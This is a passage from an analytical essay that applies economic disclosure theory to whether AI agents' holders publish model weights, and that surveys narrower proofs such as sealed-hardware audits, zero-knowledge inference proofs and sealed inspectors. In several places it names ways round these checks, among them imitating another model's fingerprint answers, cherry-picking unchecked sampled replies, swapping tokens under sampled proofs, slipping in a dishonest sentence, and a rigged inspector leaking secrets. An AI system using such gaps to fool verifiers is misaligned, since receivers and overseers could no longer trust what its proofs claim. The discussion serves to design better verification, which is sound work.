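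The law is a better excuse, but a receiver has to know what the law says. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the United States government had not released the framework behind this system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If a developer had blamed the framework for its silence, a receiver could not have checked. If a published law forbade every release, everyone would know that nobody could publish, so silence would be uninformative. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech in American law,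 so a developer may itself be unsure what the government can forbid.

Some operators cannot publish their agent's weights because they chose to use a closed model. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models, either because closed ones would have cost too much at high volume or because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data. Other firms could have done the same and then pointed to public weights. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reviews several models that change Dye's by letting the sender decide whether to acquire evidence. An operator that could have used an open model in effect faces that decision, since acquiring the evidence would mean switching to a less capable or less convenient model. If it would lose little by switching, the receiver can reasonably ask why it chose a model that nobody can inspect. The choice reveals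 less if the operator made it before it knew how its agent would behave.

Dye uncertainty therefore matters most for firms that might have trained or retrained their own model but haven't said whether they did. Everyone knows that a leading developer has its own model's weights, so the cost of publishing is a more likely reason for its silence. A small business that built its agent on a well-known rented model obviously doesn't have the weights.

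### Can a sender prove that it could not publish?

The hiding works only because senders who can't disclose can't prove that they can't. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, explicitly assumes that a seller without information cannot credibly show that it has none. Jiang points to the same condition in several later models, where unraveling fails because receivers don't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

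For rented models, the assumption may be too pessimistic. A model provider could sign a statement that a particular agent runs on its servers and that the operator has never had the weights. Suppose that a quarter of senders are unable to publish and that all of them can get such a statement. They would all show it, because they would then receive 0.5, the average value, instead of 0.33 for staying silent. The only senders who show neither weights nor a statement would then be those that could have published. Unraveling starts again among them, and the value of silence falls to 0.

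This works only partly if a few unable senders have no statement to show. If nine in ten unable senders can get one, the rest make up 3.2% of the senders without a statement. Receivers then value silence at 0.15, and 18% of the senders without a statement stay silent, most of them by choice. Providers would have to offer statements to nearly all their customers before receivers could treat silence as proof of the worst.

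Little of this exists yet. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm who sent the request. But that signature shows that the agent belongs to OpenAI, which has the weights and so could publish them. A provider would need to issue a similar signature for agents that its customers run. Seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details and network addresses, while six use browser-like identifiers and ordinary local or home addresses, which makes their traffic look human. For 21 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI, so a receiver may not know that it is dealing with an agent, let alone who has the agent's weights.

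Developers have not become more forthcoming in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 for openness about their models, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added companies and questions, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

Like an attestation, a provider's statement would have to cover the replies the receiver relies on. It would also have to cover every model the agent uses. In a survey of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues, 59% combined more than one model. An operator might therefore truthfully show that it rents the largest model while hiding a smaller one of its own that makes the decisions.

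A receiver can investigate without anyone's help. The short tests that identify a model by asking for its favourite numbers and colours could show that an agent behaves like a particular closed model, which would support an operator's claim that it has no weights to show. However, these tests are wrong about one time in ten, and an operator that wanted to seem unable to publish could imitate a well-known model's answers.

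Later events can also reveal that a sender was able to publish all along. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news from another source and the manager then releases information showing that things are not quite so bad, the manager must have been withholding it. In the case where a quarter of senders are unable to publish, silence is worth 0.33. If an incident then shows that a silent sender's agent is worth at most 0.5, the value of silence falls to 0.17. An able sender whose agent is worth 0.25 was better off staying silent before the incident but is now better off publishing, which shows the receiver that it could have published earlier.

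One sender's disclosure can weaken other senders' excuse for silence. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks announced their levels of default on Third World loans after Citibank reported its own. Once one bank had reported a figure, investors presumably found it harder to believe that the others had none. Likewise, if one developer publishes weights under rules that nobody else has seen, receivers learn that the rules allow it for at least one model. If their estimate of the chance that a similar developer cannot publish fell from 25% to 1% as a result, the value of silence would fall from 0.33 to 0.09.

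The same applies to a sender's own past. Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, models a firm over two periods when investors don't know how much disclosure costs it. If the firm discloses in the first period, investors infer that its cost is low and judge any later silence more harshly. Firms with low costs generally disclose more, to show that their costs are low, and firms with high costs disclose less, because they don't want investors to expect later disclosures that would be too costly for them. A developer that has published one agent's weights would similarly find it hard to claim that it can't publish the next one's.

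Penalizing senders that are found to have hidden something can reduce disclosure. In the 2015 paper, Dye considers a seller that must pay the buyer damages if an investigation shows that it withheld information, in proportion to how much the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range of cases, raising these damages makes sellers disclose less often.

In the uniform example, suppose that a quarter of senders cannot publish, and that investigators expose half of those that hide and make them repay the overpayment. A hiding sender still keeps half of its gain on average, so hiding remains worthwhile for any agent worth less than *s*. Receivers expect some of their money back, so they will pay more for a silent agent. The value of silence rises from 0.33 to 0.39, and the share of silent agents rises from 50% to 54%. A flat fine paid to the state works better because it takes the same amount from every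 sender caught hiding, however little the sender gained. An expected fine of 0.1 lowers the share of silent agents from 50% to 43%.

### Inability as an infinite cost

Economists long treated the cost of disclosure and the inability to disclose as separate explanations for silence. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues combine them. Each sender has a disclosure cost *C*, which only the sender knows and which it can't prove. A sender that is unable to disclose has an infinite cost. A sender with cost *C* publishes if *x* − *C* is at least *s*, so the value of silence solves a single equation:

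*s* = E[*x* | *x* < *s* + *C*]

If *C* is always zero, the result is full unraveling. If *C* is the same positive amount for every agent, we get the fixed-cost result, and if it is zero for some agents and infinite for others, we get Dye's result. The same theory also covers other patterns, including costs that rise with quality.

Suppose that a quarter of senders can't publish and that publishing costs the rest 0.1. An able sender publishes if its agent is worth at least *t* = *s* + 0.1, so

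*t* − 0.1 = [0.25 · ½ + 0.75*t* · *t*/2] / [0.25 + 0.75*t*]

which simplifies to 0.375*t*² + 0.175*t* − 0.15 = 0. The solution is *t* = 0.44, and silence is worth 0.34.

| Obstacle to publishing | Able senders publish if their agent is worth at least | What a silent agent is worth on average | Agents that stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0.1 for everyone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% |
| A quarter of senders unable | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
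| A quarter unable, cost of 0.1 for the rest | 0.44 | 0.34 | 58% |

When some senders can't publish, adding the publishing cost makes more of the others stay silent but hardly changes the average value of silent agents. The newly silent agents are worth between 0.33 and 0.44, close to the previous average, so they barely move it. Smith's notes explain this with a general result that economists call the minimum principle. In Dye's equilibrium, the average value of silent agents is as low as any rule about who publishes could make it, and a curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in who publishes has little effect on the average. A receiver that already seriously doubts whether senders can publish therefore needs a good estimate of how many can't, but not a precise estimate of a small publishing cost.

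Uncertainty about the cost helps some senders and hurts others. Suppose that publishing costs half of the senders nothing and the other half 0.4, and that receivers can't tell which are which. Then *s*² = E[*C*²] = 0.08, so silence is worth 0.28 and 48% of senders stay silent. (For uniform quality, *s*² equals the average squared cost as long as *s* plus the highest cost is no more than 1.) If every sender faced the average cost of 0.2, silence would be worth 0.2 and 40% would stay silent. Squaring gives extra weight to high costs, so a few senders with a very good reason for secrecy can make receivers judge the others' silence much less harshly.

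Bird proved a general version of this for a single period. If receivers knew each sender's cost in the example, every sender that could publish for free would do so. Because they don't, free publishers with agents worth less than 0.28 stay silent and pass for high-cost senders, which hurts the senders whose costs really are high. If receivers knew their cost, silence would bring them 0.4, and they would publish only agents worth more than 0.8. Now silence brings them 0.28, and they publish any agent worth more than 0.68. A developer for whom publishing really is costly would therefore like to prove it, just as an operator with a rented model would like to prove that it can't publish.

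Bertomeu and colleagues tested the theory on 19,060 yearly observations of firms that did or did not forecast their earnings. Models with only a fixed cost or only an inability to disclose predict that no firm discloses news below a certain level, yet firms often forecast bad earnings. A random cost can account for this, because firms with a low or even negative cost gain from disclosing whatever their news. To fit the data, the cost had to vary widely, with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.0, measured in standard deviations of earnings. The model's estimated value for silent firms was only 0.11 below expectations on the same scale. These estimates assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news, which could not be confirmed from the data. The method also relies on silent firms eventually reporting their earnings. A receiver seldom finds out what an agent's unpublished weights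 would have shown, so weight holders' costs would be hard to estimate this way.

### Which equilibrium should a receiver expect?

When inability is the only obstacle, silence can have only one value, as Bertomeu and colleagues show in a short proof. Nobody pays a disclosure cost in that case, so the average payment to senders must equal the average quality of their agents. Suppose silence could be worth either a low or a high amount. With the higher amount, no sender would receive less and every silent sender would receive more, so the average payment would be higher. But the average quality of the agents is the same in both cases, so the two amounts can't both be right.

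The proof fails when publishing uses up value, because senders that publish less also waste less, so they can all be better off. Several values of silence may then be consistent with the same facts. In the example with two overlapping groups of senders and a flat cost of 3, the possible values were 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the highest value, which occurs in the equilibrium with the least disclosure.

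Their argument applies Farrell's test again. Suppose everyone expects silence to be worth 2.9, and some senders propose that receivers value it at 5.8. Silent senders would gain, and so would senders that now publish and net between 2.9 and 5.8 after the cost of publishing. These two groups are exactly the senders that would stay silent if silence were worth 5.8, so a receiver can accept the proposal without overvaluing silence. The same reasoning rules out the equilibrium at 3.7, which also has the defect that a higher cost of publishing leads to more disclosure.

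This argument works better for senders that can coordinate than for receivers. In the model, receivers only pay what agents are worth on average, so they have no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another. But a buyer that would use the weights to avoid a dangerous agent has a reason to prefer more disclosure. If many such buyers announced that they would treat silence as the worst news, senders might come to expect this, and that harsher interpretation of silence would then also be correct.

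But another of their results is that the wasteful public spending that could restore full revelation when publishing is costly also works when some senders can't publish at all. Suppose that a quarter of senders have no weights to show and don't know what the weights would reveal. Each could publicly spend 0.5 on something useless. Receivers pay 0.5, the average value, for the agent of anyone who does this, and nothing for the agent of anyone who neither publishes nor spends. A sender who can publish but copies the spending instead would be left with 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is no better than publishing even the worst agent, so every sender who can publish does.

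Senders would have little reason to settle on this outcome either. Those that cannot publish get nothing, instead of the 0.33 they would get in Dye's equilibrium, and those that can publish but have agents worth less than 0.33 also lose. No sender gains, and a quarter of the total value is wasted. Farrell's test also counts against this outcome. Senders could propose that receivers value silence at 0.33, and receivers could safely agree because the senders that gained would be exactly those that stay silent in Dye's equilibrium. A signed statement from the model provider would reveal just as much and let the sender that cannot publish keep its 0.5.

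## Do all agents want to be seen in the same way?

In every case so far, all holders have wanted the receiver to think their agents are better, in the same sense of "better". Sellers of a good fit this pattern because buyers pay more for a product they think is better, whatever its actual quality. Agents that bargain, compete or make threats may not. A firm that publishes its agent's weights reveals them to both partners and rivals. It may want a prospective partner to see the agent as accommodating, so that the partner will invest in a joint project, but want a rival to see it as stubborn, so that the rival won't try to push it around.

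Even rivals can all want to be seen in the same way. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives sufficient conditions for parties to reveal everything before they play a game, with examples in which they do and don't. In one example, firms that make the same product each know only their own costs. Every firm wants the others to think its costs are low, because they will then produce less. The others therefore infer that a firm that hides its costs has high ones.

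The argument can also hold when an agent has two audiences. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be yielding, moderate or tough, and its holder's earnings depend only on what partners and rivals believe about it.

| What others believe | Earned from partners | Earned from rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tough | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If every holder is silent and earnings follow the average belief, each gets 4. The tough agent's holder publishes to get 5. Staying silent then earns 3.5, so the yielding agent's holder publishes to get 4, and only the moderate agent's holder stays silent. Unraveling works as before, but on the total, and silence now reveals an agent in the middle of the scale. A partner would be wrong to take silence as a sign of toughness, the trait it fears most.

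### The worst-case test

What matters is whether receivers can hold some belief about a silent agent that no holder would welcome. Let *v*(*s* | *t*) be what the holder of a type-*t* agent gets when everyone believes that the agent is of type *s*. That holder wants to pass for *s* if

*v*(*s* | *t*) > *v*(*t* | *t*)

A worst-case type of a group is a member that no other member wants to pass for. Seidmann and Winter introduced the idea in 1997 for one sender and one receiver, and Hagenbach and colleagues extended it to games with many players. If receivers assume that a silent holder is a worst-case type, no holder gains by staying silent. The worst-case type is the quality-0 agent in the basic four-agent example and the moderate agent in the table above.

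The test uses a graph with an arrow from each type to every type it wants to pass for. Hagenbach and colleagues proved that every group of types has a worst-case type if and only if the arrows never form a loop. When there is no loop and every sender can prove its type, full disclosure is an equilibrium, although there may be others.

Unraveling can work even if holders don't all want the top reputation. If each wants its agent to look slightly tougher than it is, but not so tough that the other side walks away, all the arrows point towards greater toughness. No loop can then form, and receivers can attribute silence to the softest agent. Loops also can't form if what a holder gains from a belief doesn't depend on what its agent is really like, as in the table. A weaker condition is enough to rule out loops. Whenever one holder would gain by having its agent pass for a tougher one, the holders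 of all agents tougher than its own must gain from that same change in reputation. This condition fails when holders of yielding agents and holders of tough agents want each other's reputations.

### Two agents that want to trade places

This could easily happen with two audiences. A tough agent can protect itself whatever its rivals think, so its holder mainly needs to win over partners. A yielding agent attracts partners easily, but rivals that know its character will exploit it. Suppose the holders earn the following amounts.

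| | Others believe it is yielding | Others believe it is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding agent | 1 | 3 |
| Tough agent | 3 | 1 |

Both holders get 1 if they publish. If others think a silent agent is tough with probability *p*, the yielding agent's holder gets 1 + 2*p* by staying silent, and the tough agent's holder gets 3 − 2*p*. The first publishes only if *p* is 0 and the second only if *p* is 1, so no belief about silent agents would make both publish. The two amounts always add up to 4, so any belief that makes silence less attractive to one holder makes it more attractive to the other.

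Both holders therefore stay silent, even though publishing is free and everyone knows they can do it. If the two types are equally common, each holder gets 2. If nine agents in ten are tough, the yielding agent's holder gets 2.8 and the tough agent's holder gets 1.2, which is still more than publishing would bring. Either way, receivers learn nothing from the silence.

*Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) describes a company that competes with another in mobile phones and has privately decided whether to enter the tablet market too. If it is going to enter, it wants its competitor to think it isn't, so that the competitor won't prepare. If it is staying out, it wants the competitor to expect it to enter and waste money defending the tablet market. This creates a loop in which each type of company wants to be mistaken for the other. The same loop arises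 whenever an agent's weights would show a rival where to concentrate its defences.

A holder with two audiences would often prefer to inform only one. *Disclosing Information to Interacting Agents* (Eliaz and Forges, 2012) studies a party that can privately inform two others, in games where the more one of them does, the less worthwhile it is for the other to act. If the informing party can commit to a policy in advance, its best policy is to tell one of them everything and the other nothing. A holder that publishes its weights can't do this, but one that could show them only to chosen parties might.

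Receivers can sometimes force disclosure despite a loop by responding to silence in a way that hurts every type. Suppose receivers in the last example refuse to deal with any unpublished agent, which leaves its holder with 0. Both holders would then publish and get 1. But the threat is credible only if receivers would rather refuse than deal with an agent of unknown type. Hagenbach and colleagues work through a similar case, in which an adviser with a hidden bias knows which of two policies is better. Full revelation is possible if the listener would rather keep the status quo than choose at random, and the adviser would rather have its less favoured policy than the status quo.

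Loops also make a difference in practice. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet had 354 people, mostly science students, play games in which a sender saw two cards, each yellow or blue, and could show both, one or neither. The receiver earned money for identifying the pair correctly. Receivers were right 80% of the time in games without a loop and 62% of the time in games with one.

In one of the games with a loop, senders with two yellow cards wanted to pass for senders with two blue cards, and vice versa, while senders with one of each were happy to reveal them. In theory, receivers could have forced full disclosure by assuming that every silent sender had a mixed pair, because neither of the other types would have gained from being mistaken for one. Receivers did this only 8% of the time. The assumption would have been odd, since senders with nothing to gain from hiding nearly always showed both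 cards.

### Deal or no deal

Even when all holders want to look better on the same scale, some may not need to look any better. In the original argument, the receiver pays or buys a little more whenever its estimate of the holder's quality rises, but many receivers only accept or refuse. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a high-quality holder may then not mind being grouped with worse ones, as long as the receiver still accepts.

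Suppose an agent's value to the receiver is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver's best alternative is worth 0.4, so it deals, on fixed terms, with any agent it expects to be worth at least that much. If every holder is silent, the receiver expects each agent to be worth 0.5 and deals with them all. Even the holder of an agent worth 0.9 gains nothing by publishing, because it already has its deal. Universal silence is therefore stable, even if publishing has no drawbacks for the holder and the receiver knows who can publish.

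In a second stable outcome, the receiver refuses silent agents, and every holder whose agent is worth more than 0.4 publishes. The other holders can't get a deal either way. If they stay silent, their agents are worth 0.2 on average, so the receiver is right to refuse them. The receiver prefers this outcome because it gains an average of 0.18 per agent over its alternative, compared with 0.1 when it deals with everyone unseen.

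A higher bar rules out universal silence. If the receiver insists on 0.75, silent agents can't get a deal, because if they could, the holders of the worst agents would stay silent too and the average value of silent agents would fall below the bar. Holders of agents above 0.75 therefore publish. The others have no reason to, and if none of them does, silent agents are worth 0.375 on average. The receiver learns only that a silent agent is below the bar, and can't tell an agent worth 0.74 from one worth nothing.

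Senders do better if they can prove part of the truth. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, use the same bar of 0.75 in an example where senders can prove any true statement about their quality. If all senders above 0.5 prove only that they are above 0.5, their average quality is exactly 0.75, so the receiver deals with all of them, twice as many as under full disclosure. The receiver gains nothing on average from these deals. Senders below 0.5 can't prove the same statement, because it would be false for them. Senders above 0.75 could prove more, but they have no reason to because they already get the deal.

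With a third option, the best agents can end up grouped with some poor ones, while those in between form a separate group. Suppose the receiver offers a trial contract if it expects an agent's value to be at least 0.5 and a full contract if it expects at least 0.75, and a trial is worth half as much to the agent as a full contract. In the equilibrium that Shishkin and colleagues find best for senders, agents between 0.31 and 0.69 get the trial. Those above 0.69 get the full contract, and so do those between 0.25 and 0.31, because the best agents raise the group's average enough to include them. The agents in the middle can't gain by revealing themselves, because each is below 0.75. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here.

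### Bargaining

Publishing can also give the other side the entire gain from a trade. Suppose an agent's weights reveal its limit, the highest price it will pay, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that it faces a single seller with no costs. If nobody publishes, the seller does best to charge 0.5. Half of the agents buy, paying on average 0.25 less than their limits. If an agent's holder publishes its weights, the seller charges that agent its limit, and it saves nothing.

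No holder can therefore gain by publishing, but full disclosure is still an equilibrium. If the seller assumes that a silent agent would pay the maximum and charges it 1, every holder gets 0 whether or not it publishes. This sceptical belief is the reverse of the usual one, in which a buyer assumes that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality. But because holders are indifferent, they have only a weak reason to publish, and they would stop if they thought the seller might charge a silent agent any less than 1.

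Ali and colleagues proved that many outcomes are possible in such cases. If senders can prove any true statement about themselves, then almost any pair of average payoffs to sender and receiver that some scheme for informing the receiver could produce is also an equilibrium of voluntary disclosure. Their result covers customers of a monopoly insurer. It also covers politicians with a veto, who would get an offer barely better than the status quo if they revealed exactly which policy they wanted. The meaning of silence then depends largely on convention, so receivers in two markets with identical agents and rules could interpret it differently and both be right.

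Bargaining can also break down. The strong country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example keeps inspectors out because they would see its weak point as well as its army. The weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the opponent won't attack on a guess because it would lose more if it guessed wrong than it would gain if it guessed right. But without inspections, an opponent that thinks the country is unlikely to be strong offers too little territory, and the two go to war.

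### Contests

In a contest, such as a research race or a bid for a public contract, all competitors spend effort or money but only the winner gets the prize. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) studies two firms that each know how much winning is worth to themselves but not to the other. The firm that spends more wins, and neither recovers what it spent. When each firm decides for itself whether to share its information, sharing leaves it strictly worse off whatever the other does.

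A firm that badly wants to win can lower its expected profit by announcing this, even though the news might scare the other firm off. Suppose the value of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A firm with value *s* then expects a higher profit if neither firm discloses than if it alone does. The first profit is *s*²/2, and the second, from the formulas of Kovenock and colleagues, is *s* · e^(−1/*s*).

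| Value of winning to the firm | Expected profit if neither discloses | Expected profit if it alone discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

When the firm that values winning most discloses, a rival that values winning at less than 0.37 gives up. But a rival that values it at more than 0.49 spends more than it would have without the disclosure, and the rival that values it most spends 0.63 instead of 0.5. The firm gains less from discouraging weak rivals than it loses from provoking strong ones. In this example, the firm that values winning most also loses the most by disclosing, so a firm's silence doesn't indicate that it is weak.

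How much a firm values winning may be in its agent's private instructions and not in the weights. However, Kovenock and colleagues show that the result also holds when firms value the prize equally but differ in how easily they can produce effort, which an agent's weights might well reveal.

These results don't quite rule out full disclosure. If firms decide after learning their own values, there is one equilibrium in which nobody discloses and another in which everybody does. In the second, each firm must believe that a silent rival values the prize exactly as much as it does, and so it fights hard against that rival. Even then, every firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite this work and Martini's *Essays in market and mechanism design* (2018) as evidence that disclosure can fail even when it has no cost and there is no doubt about who can disclose.

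Ordinary price competition can have a similar effect. *Strategic Information Disclosure* examines firms whose products have several attributes that customers value differently. Better-informed customers may respond more strongly to price, which drives prices down. A firm may therefore keep its quality secret even if that quality is high and disclosure is free.

In an unequal contest, the favourite may want to look strong and the underdog weak. Ewerhart and Lareida, in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, study contests in which luck plays a part and one side is clearly the favourite. They find that full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome. The strongest kind of favourite reveals itself to discourage the underdog, and the weakest kind of underdog reveals itself so that the favourite will ease off. Silence therefore suggests that a favourite is weaker than it could be, or that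 an underdog is stronger. The result may not hold when the two sides are too alike. So a small firm's agent facing a leading developer's might have good reason to publish its weights, while two leading developers of similar strength might both keep theirs private.

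## Must the agent publish its weights, or would a narrower proof do?

The seller in Grossman's example can prove how many apples are in the box without opening it. If all the apples weigh the same, the seller can put the closed box on a scale, and the buyer learns the number of apples but not their variety or who grew them. The buyer's scepticism forces the seller to reveal the number, because the price depends on it, but gives the seller no reason to open the box if weighing it is easier.

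The receiver wants to know a fact, such as whether an agent keeps its promises when a better offer arrives. Publishing the weights is one way to establish this. A narrow proof establishes the same fact and reveals little else. If giving the proof is less burdensome for the holder of the weights than publishing them, unraveling forces the holder to give the proof, and the weights can stay private.

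To make this precise, let publishing the weights cost *c*ʷ and giving the narrow proof cost *c*ⁿ. Let *a* be the average quality of the agents whose holders give the proof and stop there, which is what a receiver pays for them. The holder of an agent of quality *x* then publishes only if *x* − *c*ʷ is more than *a* − *c*ⁿ, or

*x* − *a* > *c*ʷ − *c*ⁿ

A holder publishes the weights only if what they prove beyond the narrow proof is worth more than the extra cost of publishing them. If the narrow proof shows an agent's exact quality, *a* equals *x* and the left side is zero, so a holder publishes only if publishing costs less than the narrow proof.

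A coarser proof can also be enough. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that publishing costs 0.1, and that holders can prove for free which of *n* equal grades their agent falls into. Without grades, the 80% of holders with agents above 0.2 publish. With a single pass mark at 0.5, only those between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.7 publish, to stand out from others in the same grade, and the share falls to 60%. In general the share is 1 − 0.2*n*, so it is 20% with four grades and zero with five. With five grades, even the best agent in each grade is worth only 0.1 more than the grade's average, so its holder gains nothing after paying to publish.

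### Audits that report only a score

A test score is the most familiar narrow proof, but outsiders usually can't verify it, and either the developer has to reveal its weights or the auditor has to reveal its questions to produce it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) proposes running the whole test inside sealed hardware, the same kind that produces attestations. This design keeps both the weights and the questions secret even if the developer and the auditor don't trust each other, and it lets users verify that they are dealing with a model that complied.

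The holder loads its weights into the sealed machine and the auditor loads its questions. The machine runs the test, signs a statement that links the score to a hash of the weights, and releases nothing else. A receiver that later deals with the agent checks for the same hash in the attestation that comes with the agent's replies. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so they showed that the method works without putting a valuable secret at risk. If the overhead is close to the 3% to 15% that Cai and colleagues measured for protected hardware, such an audit needs only slightly more resources than the test itself.

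How much a score proves depends on the number of situations tested. Suppose an agent breaks its promises in a share *p* of tempting situations, and the auditor tests it in *n* of them, chosen at random. The agent gets a perfect score with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 situations, an agent that breaks one promise in a hundred gets a perfect score 5% of the time, but one that breaks one promise in a thousand gets it 74% of the time. It takes about 3,000 situations to bring the second figure down to 5%.

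A receiver with the weights can search for the situations in which the agent behaves worst, instead of relying on random ones. An auditor can run the same search without publication by putting a search program, rather than a fixed list of questions, into the sealed machine and having it report only the worst behaviour found. Publication still has the advantage that anyone can run a new test on the weights next year without asking the holder, whereas a holder that relies on audits can refuse the next one.

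If the holder picks the questions, the receiver should assume, like Milgrom's buyer, that the agent would do no better on the questions left out than on the worst one reported. A holder that owns the sealed machine may also be able to forge the score, so a neutral company has to host the audit.

### Proofs with hidden weights

Cryptography can do the same job without a trusted machine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The weights therefore stay secret however many proofs the receiver collects, unlike with Sable.

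Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used to produce each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second on a single H100 graphics chip. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that an older system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

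Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the other time, data and computing requirements. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and must be done once for every 16 million or so requests. Each request of 1,024 tokens produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which the receiver can check in 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Proving takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

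A receiver could use such proofs to find out whether an agent keeps its promises.

1. The holder publishes a commitment to its agent's weights.
2. The receiver chooses its test situations and sends them to the agent.
3. The agent answers each one with a proof, and the receiver counts the broken promises.
4. In the real negotiation, the receiver asks for proofs under the same commitment.

Because the holder commits before it sees the questions, it can't retrain the agent to suit them without changing the commitment. At FlashProve's speed, proving the answers to 300 situations of 1,024 tokens each takes one chip about 47 minutes. The receiver downloads 5.6 gigabytes of proofs and needs 85 minutes to check them. For 3,000 situations, the proving takes nearly eight hours, which is a lot for a small purchase but very little for a holder that would otherwise have to publish its weights.

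FlashProve's present limits are more serious than its price. Solberg notes that, by default, a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token after the text in the window. This is enough if the receiver poses each situation so that the agent must answer in one word, such as "keep" or "break", but not for a negotiation. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser test than whether the model would have chosen that token. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so a holder could generate several replies and pick the most favorable. It also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, and its window of 1,024 tokens is shorter than many contracts.

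Like Sable, it proves a whole-number version of the model. That version's preferred next token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the model's basic dimensions have to be public, so a developer that treats its architecture as a trade secret still has to reveal part of it.

The receiver must also trust the software. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match. Constantin quotes the company as calling the work "intermediate progress".

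*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that proofs of this kind show that an output came from the weights the sender committed to, but not that those weights are what the sender claims. In the four steps above, the receiver relies on its own tests to check that claim.

None of this covers the agent's private instructions, which can matter as much as its weights. *FlashProve-Next* proposes a commitment that includes hidden instructions, so a holder could prove, without revealing them, that its agent has the same instructions in the negotiation as in the tests. In a trial with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the checking program rejected a proof made with altered instructions. To save effort, the method proves only a random sample of the calculation. With its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The method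 is meant to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, and its guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output. A seller could therefore probably have its agent write one dishonest sentence without being caught.

Other narrow proofs do not involve the conversation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys systems that prove facts about models. One proves that committed weights reach a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main parts of such a proof take 131 seconds for 512 tokens, and the auditor can check the result in under half a second. Another proves that each step of a model's retraining used the declared data. A firm that had lightly retrained a public model could use it to show which data it used, but at two to four minutes per step, a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours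 to prove. That would also be a proof about the agent's history, and it would establish how the agent behaves only if the receiver knows how such training affects behavior.

### An inspector that leaves only an answer

Audits and proofs both need a question written down in advance. Sometimes a receiver can't supply one. It may want to look around, follow up whatever seems odd, and then form a judgement. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest letting AGIs inspect copies of one another, which would allow this, but in its simple form gives the inspector access to everything in the copy.

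A sealed machine could limit what the receiver learns about the agent. The holder puts in a copy of the agent, and the receiver puts in an inspector, which may itself be an AI agent. The inspector can examine the weights however it likes, but the machine releases only one answer from a list both sides have agreed on, such as "keeps its promises" or "does not keep its promises", and erases everything else. An inventor who fears that an investor will steal an idea could have it inspected in the same way.

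A yes-or-no answer about an agent's weights reveals at most one bit of information. The weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up about 1.6 trillion bits when stored at four bits per parameter, so even a million such answers would reveal less than a millionth of the file, too little for anyone to rebuild the agent.

However, even a one-bit answer can reveal something the holder didn't agree to share. Suppose a country's only secret apart from its strength is which of two places its weak point is in. A dishonest inspector could answer "strong" if the country is strong and the weak point is in the first place, and "not strong" otherwise. A receiver who gets the answer "strong" then also learns where to attack. To prevent this, the holder needs to examine the inspector before letting it in. It could run the inspector on copies of its own agent that differ only in the weak point, and check that the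 answer stays the same.

The receiver may not want to let the holder examine the inspector, because a holder that has studied it can prepare an agent to fool it. If the inspector is an AI agent, examining it properly may require its weights, so the receiver would face the same disclosure problem as the holder. A neutral party could write the inspector, or both sides could commit to their files before either sees the other's. Letting the holder see the answer and veto it doesn't help. The holder would have no reason to veto "keeps its promises", so the receiver would take a veto to mean that the agent doesn't keep them.

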